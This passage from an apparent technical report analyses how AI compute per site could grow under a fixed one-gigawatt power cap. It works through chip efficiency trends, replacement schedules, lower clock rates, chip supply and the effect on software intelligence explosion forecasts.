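To do ten times as much four-bit arithmetic per joule as Rubin, a new chip would have to use less than 7 femtojoules per operation, including conversion. To reach that, HERMES would have to become about 15 times as efficient at its low precision, and Lightmatter's processor about 180 times. Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for future accelerators, measured at the wall plug. A Rubin site uses about 160 femtojoules per operation at peak speed, so an accelerator that used 100 femtojoules would be only 1.6 times as efficient.

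They think the lower part of the range is possible with an analogue cell of two transistors and one capacitor, which does a multiply-add by moving a few charges. The estimate covers only the cell. The cell's transistors would have to respond in proportion to their input and hold charge without leaking, but manufacturers have optimised transistors to switch fully on or off.

More efficient arithmetic also does not reduce the energy a chip uses for memory and external links. If these take 30 per cent of the chip's power, arithmetic that used no energy would make it only 3.3 times as efficient. Analogue memory avoids part of this limit by storing weights where the computation happens, but it would need far denser devices to hold a large model. Photonic and reversible processors still have to fetch their weights, so they would gain most in training and large batches, where each fetched weight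 is used many times.

Reversible logic mainly needs to recover more energy in a modern manufacturing process. To become ten times as efficient, the logic must lose at most 10 per cent of the energy that conventional switching would use. Ice River's adder still lost 71 per cent. Matrix multiplication suits reversible logic because it erases few bits per operation, but the slower clock would require more silicon for the same output. A superconducting machine would first need a working matrix unit, with enough cold memory nearby to keep it supplied with data.

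Training is harder than inference, especially on analogue hardware, because it changes every weight at each step and writing a value precisely to a device takes much longer than reading it. Katti and colleagues note that most brain-inspired chips still run models trained on GPUs. They doubt that racks of these chips will run alongside Nvidia's GPUs soon, because the hardware, the software and the means to serve many users in batches do not yet exist at that scale. They expect earlier use in sensors and robots, where models are small and a few watts are enough.

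## A one-gigawatt site with no new power

Suppose a data centre's owner can replace its chips but cannot raise its power supply above one gigawatt. If computation per watt keeps growing by 34 to 40 per cent a year, the newest chips will do 4.3 to 5.4 times as much work on the same power after five years, and 19 to 29 times as much after ten. The whole site gains less, about 3.8-fold in five years at the higher rate, because the owner replaces only part of the hardware each year. Leading AI supercomputers have recently gained that much in about a year and a half, but their power supply was also growing.

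### Five and ten years of newer chips

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that each H100 needs up to 1,700 W of facility power, counting servers, networking and cooling, so a gigawatt could run about 588,000 of them. The other two rows use the numbers of GPUs per megawatt calculated earlier.

| Chips filling the site | Number | 16-bit (10²⁰ FLOP/s) | 8-bit (10²⁰ FLOP/s) | 4-bit (10²⁰ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
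| H100 | 588,000 | 5.8 | 12 | – |
| GB200 | 341,000 | 8.5 | 17 | 34 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 178,000 | 7.1 | 31 | 62 |

At 16 bits, replacing H100s with GB200s increases the site's compute by almost half, but then moving to Rubin at full power reduces it. An owner who always uses the lowest precision available gets 5.3 times as much compute with Rubin as with the H100, a gain of about 52 per cent a year. The steady rates in the next table average over these uneven changes.

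| What grows | Per year | Five years | Ten years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, AI supercomputers | × 1.34 | × 4.3 | × 19 | 2.4 years |
| Efficiency, leading chips | × 1.4 | × 5.4 | × 29 | 2.1 years |
| Compute of leading AI supercomputers | × 2.5 | × 98 | × 9,500 | 9 months |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | × 5 | × 3,100 | × 9.8 million | 5 months |

Pilz and colleagues estimated the growth in supercomputer compute, and Epoch AI the growth in training compute since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times a year. The share of supercomputer growth that came from efficiency is best measured on a logarithmic scale, because the factors multiply:

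ln 1.34 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.32

Efficiency gains therefore accounted for about a third of the growth, and added power for most of the rest. The split is approximate because the measured rates don't match exactly. Pilz and colleagues found that power doubled each year, which combined with the 1.34-fold gain in efficiency gives 2.7-fold growth, slightly more than the 2.5-fold growth they measured directly.

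Newer data give nearly the same share. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to its energy page. In seven months, power grows by seven tenths of a doubling, and efficiency accounts for the other three tenths. Efficiency therefore improves by about 43 per cent a year, though rounding either doubling time differently would change this figure noticeably.

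Training compute has grown faster than supercomputer performance, partly because companies train for longer. The largest runs became 1.4 times longer each year between 2019 and 2025. Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. Owners used the rest for experiments, other models and serving users. A company with capped power could therefore keep increasing the compute of its largest run for a while by giving it more of the site. At the recent growth rate, a tenfold increase would cover 1.4 years.

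Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for the end of the decade shows how much of the growth needs new power. It expected the largest training run in 2030 to use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained in 2024:

5,000 ≈ 200 (power) × 4 (chip efficiency) × 2 (8-bit arithmetic) × 3 (longer runs)

Without the factor of 200 for power, the largest run would grow only 24-fold, and only 8-fold of that comes from more operations per joule. The forecast's assumption about precision was conservative, since Nvidia already trains large models mostly in four bits. But even if lower precision gave another doubling, the largest run would still be about 100 times smaller than forecast.

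Useful output can grow faster than rated compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. An owner who mainly runs agents could therefore gain more from new chips than the table shows, as long as memory and networking keep improving faster than arithmetic.

### A site with chips of different ages

Few owners replace everything at once. Suppose the owner built up this site over five years, installing twice as much each year as the year before, until it reached one gigawatt. Suppose also that each year's chips were 1.4 times as efficient as the last. When the growth stops, the site looks like this:

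| Chips installed | Power (MW) | Efficiency relative to the newest | Compute (power × efficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 516 | 1.00 | 516 |
| One year ago | 258 | 0.71 | 184 |
| Two years ago | 129 | 0.51 | 66 |
| Three years ago | 65 | 0.36 | 24 |
| Four years ago | 32 | 0.26 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.80 | 798 |

The site does 80 per cent of what it would do with only the newest chips. From then on the owner replaces 200 MW of chips a year, oldest first. The first replacement removes all the chips that are three and four years old and most of those that are two years old. What remains does 714 units of work, and the new chips add 200 × 1.4 = 280, for a total of 994. That is 1.24 times the original 798. Repeating the step gives:

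| Years after the cap | Original chips left (MW) | Compute of the whole site | Efficiency of the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 800 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 600 | 1.56 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 400 | 2.03 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.74 | 3.84 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.84 | 5.38 |

After five years the site has five equal groups of chips:

200 × (1.40 + 1.96 + 2.74 + 3.84 + 5.38) = 3,065

3,065 ÷ 798 = 3.84

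With efficiency growing at 1.34 times a year, the same calculation gives 3.2, compared with 4.3 for the newest chips.

The site falls behind because its chips get older. While power was doubling, most of the hardware was new, and the average age of the chips, weighted by the power they used, was 0.8 years. With power capped, that average rises to two years. This sets the site back by almost exactly one year of progress, but the loss happens only once. From the fifth year on, the site's compute again grows by 40 per cent a year, and after ten years it is 21 times the original, compared with 29 times if the chips' average age had not risen.

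### How long the remaining headroom lasts

Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits. "How many years is that?" has two answers. At 1.4 times a year, chips would take

ln 207 ÷ ln 1.4 = 15.8 years

to use up the headroom, counted from the H100's release in 2022. One standard deviation either way in the estimate gives 11 to 21 years. But the whole improvement is worth only 5.8 years of growth at the 2.5 times a year that leading supercomputers have managed, or 3.3 years at the rate of training compute. An owner with capped power would wait until about 2038 for an increase that recent growth would have delivered by 2028.

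Later chips have already used some of the headroom or, in some formats, changed the starting point. The next table uses the headroom calculated earlier for each chip.

| Starting point | Headroom | Years to use it up at 1.4× | Worth in years at 2.5× | Worth in years at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16 bits | × 207 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| GB200, 16 bits | × 141 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Rubin, 16 bits | × 169 | 15.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
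| Rubin, 4 bits | × 309 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Rubin, 4 bits, wires and voltage as on industry roadmaps | × 6–16 | 5–8 | 2–3 | 1.1–1.7 |

At 16 bits, the GB200 raised efficiency by only about as much as one year of growth at 1.4 times a year, and the chips since then have not raised it at all. If gains stay this slow, 16-bit efficiency will reach its ceiling later than 2038, but owners will get less additional computation from the same power in the meantime. The 11-fold gain from moving to 4 bits on Rubin equals about seven years of growth at 1.4 times a year.

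The last row matters most for planning because it is the only one based on wires and voltages that the industry has forecast. On those assumptions, a capped site would have five to eight years of growth left from conventional chips. All these estimates assume that progress continues at 40 per cent a year and then stops abruptly. A gradual slowdown is more likely and would spread the same total gain over more years.

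### Replacing chips sooner

A power cap changes when an old chip is worth keeping. An owner with spare power can add new chips and keep running the old one for as long as its output is worth more than its electricity. At a site already using all its power, the old chip takes power that a newer one could use. If computation per watt grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, then after five years a new chip could do 5.4 times as much computation with the same power.

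Chips already leave frontier training quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Owners then move the chips to other work, but a site already using all its power has none to spare for that.

The next table shows the effects of faster replacement. Its costs are based on Colossus, whose hardware Pilz and colleagues valued at about $7 billion for 300 MW, or $23 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI finds that the watts per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat, so each gigawatt of new chips should cost about as much as the last.

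| Share replaced each year | Compute after five years | Hardware bill per year |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | × 2.5 | $2.3 billion |
| One fifth | × 3.8 | $4.7 billion |
| One third | × 5.0 | $7.8 billion |
| One half | × 5.8 | $11.7 billion |
| All | × 6.7 | $23 billion |

(The last two gains exceed 5.4 because the original site included older chips.)

Replacing a third of the chips rather than a fifth gives 30 per cent more compute for 67 per cent more money. An owner who could get more power would instead buy 30 per cent more chips and keep the old ones. Selling the used chips would recover part of the cost if other sites had spare power to run them.

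The price of electricity hardly affects the decision. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a one-gigawatt site for a year takes about $0.6 billion of electricity, a fraction of the hardware cost in every row. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also observes that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs. Owners facing a power cap would replace chips early to get more computation from limited power, and the saving on the electricity bill would be minor.

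### More chips at a lower clock rate

An owner can also get more computation from each watt by running more chips at lower clock rates. Power is proportional to voltage squared times clock rate. A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, and if voltage falls in proportion to clock rate, power falls with its cube, as *GreenLLM* (2025) explains. Halving the clock rate would then cut power to an eighth and energy per operation to a quarter.

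But leakage, memory and the surrounding servers draw the same power no matter how slowly the chip calculates. Suppose they account for 30 per cent of the power used per chip at full speed. The table shows the result for a site that uses its full power supply at each clock rate.

| Clock rate | Power per chip | Chips on the same power | Compute of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |
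| 90% | 0.81 | × 1.23 | × 1.11 |
| 80% | 0.66 | × 1.52 | × 1.22 |
| 60% | 0.45 | × 2.22 | × 1.33 |
| 40% | 0.34 | × 2.90 | × 1.16 |

The best clock rate is the one at which the fixed part makes up two thirds of total power, here about 60 per cent of full speed. Below that, each operation takes so long that the fixed part outweighs the saving. If the fixed part were half of the power at full speed, the largest possible gain would be 6 per cent. Real voltages can't keep falling in proportion to clock rate, so the lower rows overstate the gain. Even the largest gain, 33 per cent, is a one-time improvement smaller than a year of ordinary progress.

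Measurements on real chips show gains of similar size. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes tests at Nvidia that lowered GPU clock rates while models learned from their own answers. This work alternates between writing answers, which memory often limits, and training on them. In the best case, 8 H100s wrote answers and 32 trained. Cutting the clocks from a peak of 1,980 MHz to 1,500 and 1,200 MHz saved 28 per cent of the GPUs' energy per token and reduced throughput by only 0.4 per cent, because each group often had to wait for the other. When the same GPUs did both jobs in turn, the savings were 5 to 12 per cent. On GB200s, the reported settings saved 5 to 14 per cent.

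Those figures cover only the GPUs. The GPUs use 41 per cent of facility power, so a 28 per cent saving frees about 116 kW of each megawatt. That is enough for 13 per cent more computing, before counting any savings on cooling. Sharma and colleagues also built software that finds suitable clock rates during a run. It saved less, up to 17 per cent, because testing the settings takes time and energy.

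For text generation, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, cites a test in which limiting GPU power cut a 65-billion-parameter model's energy use by 22 to 24 per cent and its performance by 5 to 8 per cent. Setting the limit too low can slow the cards and waste energy, as *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found in tests on Blackwell cards with limits between 300 and 600 W. For a single request, the cards produced about 48 tokens a second at any limit from 400 W up. At 300 W they were 3.1 times slower, and the system used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 W. With four requests arriving per second, 300 W was the most efficient setting, but only by 4 per cent.

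A power limit also has no effect while a chip draws less than the limit, as *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) points out. The operator then has to lock the clock rate directly. Power limits still help an owner fit more machines into a site, because they prevent rare peaks from overloading the supply. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) studies servers whose eight GPUs are rated at 750 W each, or 6,000 W in total, but are limited to 4,800 W. The same supply can then power 25 per cent more servers. Within each server, software shifts power to the GPUs that need it most at that moment.

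Rubin offers the same choice through two power settings, which Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* calls Max-Q (1.8 kW) and Max-P (2.3 kW). Since a rack draws 20 per cent more power at Max-P, a one-gigawatt site could hold about 214,000 GPUs at Max-Q instead of 178,000. If each GPU lost a tenth of its speed at Max-Q, the site would do 8 per cent more work. If each lost a sixth, the owner would have bought 36,000 extra GPUs for no gain.

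NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that operating at Max-Q, with software that manages power across the site, fits up to 30 per cent more GPUs into 500 MW. The company does not say how much each GPU slows down. With 30 per cent more GPUs, the site does more computation only if each keeps more than 77 per cent of its speed.

### Chip prices and factory output

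Replacing chips early and running them slower both require buying more chips, so they compete for the same budget. Buying 23 per cent more chips and running them all at 90 per cent of full speed would add about $5 billion to the cost of a $23 billion site and give 11 per cent more compute. The same extra compute at a new site would cost about $3.7 billion, with $2.6 billion for hardware and $1.1 billion for buildings, at the $10 billion per gigawatt that Pilz and colleagues assume. Under a power cap, buying extra chips to run them slower is worthwhile only when no other site with power is available.

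By the same comparison, a chip that does 10 per cent more work at the same power saves the owner from building a tenth of another site, which would cost about $3.3 billion. A buyer could therefore pay about 14 per cent more for the chip, or more if new power is impossible to get. Until now, buyers have often preferred faster chips to more efficient ones. Tom's Hardware explains that large cloud companies value performance per system above performance per GPU, because fewer, faster GPUs need less networking. If many customers ran out of power, designers would have more reason to use transistors for wide, slow circuits instead of high clock rates.

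Factories may be unable to supply the extra chips. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies supply their memory. According to Epoch AI, production grows only as fast as its slowest part. In late 2025 that was probably high-bandwidth memory. If only this site had run out of power, its owner would have to compete for chips with companies that still had power to spare. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that power would limit training before chip manufacturing did, but the gap between the two limits was not large compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

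If every site reached its limit at once, chips would go from scarce to plentiful. In the example above, the owner installed 516 MW of chips in the last year of growth and only 200 MW a year afterwards. If all owners did the same, demand measured in watts would fall by 61 per cent, and factories running at their old rate could refill every site in about two years. Chips would become cheap relative to power, so owners could afford to replace them sooner and run them more slowly. A worldwide cap would therefore reduce computation per site by less than a cap on one company would.

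### Could AI speed up chip design?

Forethought distinguishes a feedback loop in chip technology, where AI designs better chips, from one in chip production, where AI and robots build more of them. A site with fixed power depends mainly on the first loop, since it replaces its chips without using more power.

Some steps in chip development have already become much faster. NVIDIA reports that using GPUs instead of ordinary processors cuts the calculations for photomasks (the stencils that print circuits on silicon) from two weeks to one night. It also reports that iterations on critical parts of a design run up to 15 times faster, and simulations of materials up to 55 times faster. These are a vendor's best cases, and most of the speed comes from faster computers, not from AI that invents better circuits. But engineers who can test more designs in the same time should find more efficient ones.

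The effect on the yearly rate depends on the steps that do not speed up. Saving two weeks on a set of masks shortens a two-year chip generation by 2 per cent. Suppose design and testing take 12 of the 24 months, and making masks, processing wafers, packaging and raising output take the other 12. If AI made design and testing ten times faster, a generation would still take about 13 months, and even instant design and testing would leave 12. New manufacturing processes take longer to develop, with three years between TSMC's N2 and A14. Much of that time goes into trial production, which has to happen in a real factory.

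The earlier split of the 40 per cent trend gives another way to estimate the effect. New transistors supply up to 13 per cent a year and everything else about 24 per cent. The table assumes that AI speeds up only the gains that don't come from new transistors.

| Progress in design | Efficiency per year | Newest chips, five years | Whole site, five years | Years to use up 207× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
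| As now | × 1.4 | × 5.4 | × 3.8 | 16 |
| Twice as fast | × 1.7 | × 16 | × 9 | 10 |
| 3.7 times as fast | × 2.5 | × 98 | × 40 | 6 |

For the site to increase its computation as fast as supercomputers recently have through efficiency alone, design would have to progress almost four times as fast as it does now. Even then, the site could keep up only until efficiency reached its limit. Doubling the pace of design seems possible if AI takes over most engineering work, and would roughly double the site's gains over five years. The limit would stay the same, so the gains would end sooner.

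There is a good argument that AI will do less than this. Much of the past progress in design came from adding matrix units, which was a one-time gain, and from lowering precision, where Epoch AI sees "little or no room" for number formats to shrink further. Finding new ideas to replace those gains may take all the extra design effort that AI can supply, which would keep the rate near 40 per cent instead of letting it fall. Efficiency measurements cannot yet settle this, because Rubin's designers began before AI systems could do much of the work.

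### Software intelligence explosions on capped power

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and write better algorithms, which make them better researchers and speed up progress without new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this could happen "even if hardware were held constant". Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates it with constant compute for experiments.

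These arguments hold hardware constant as a simplification, to show what software could do by itself. That assumption is wrong if only power is fixed. Compute would then grow by 24 per cent in the first year and almost fourfold in five years, allowing more experiments and more copies of the AI researchers. The existing chips would also deliver more before anyone replaced them. A site that uses 40 per cent of its peak compute could gain up to 2.5-fold from better low-level code, which AI researchers could write in weeks.

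How much this matters depends on how fast the explosion would be. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers how far experiments would limit it. In one version of its model, even unlimited research labour could make software progress at most about 32 times as fast as today while compute stayed the same. A standard production function with equal weights reproduces that number:

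speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.2

Today's compute and labour are both set to 1. Because ρ is negative, the labour term approaches zero as labour grows without limit, and the speed approaches 2⁵ = 32 times compute. The maximum speed therefore rises in proportion to compute, from 32 today to about 40 after one year on capped power and about 123 after five.

At 32 times today's speed, a decade's worth of software progress would take less than four months. Compute at the capped site would grow by only about 7 per cent in that time, with no new chip generation, so treating its hardware as fixed is accurate enough for an explosion that fast. If software progress only doubled or tripled in speed, the same progress would take three to five years. The site's compute would double or nearly quadruple in that time, and a model with fixed hardware would underestimate both the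 number of experiments and the speed of progress.

To offset this growth and keep compute constant, a government that capped power would have to lower the cap by about 20 per cent in the first year and by 29 per cent a year once the site had replaced its original chips.
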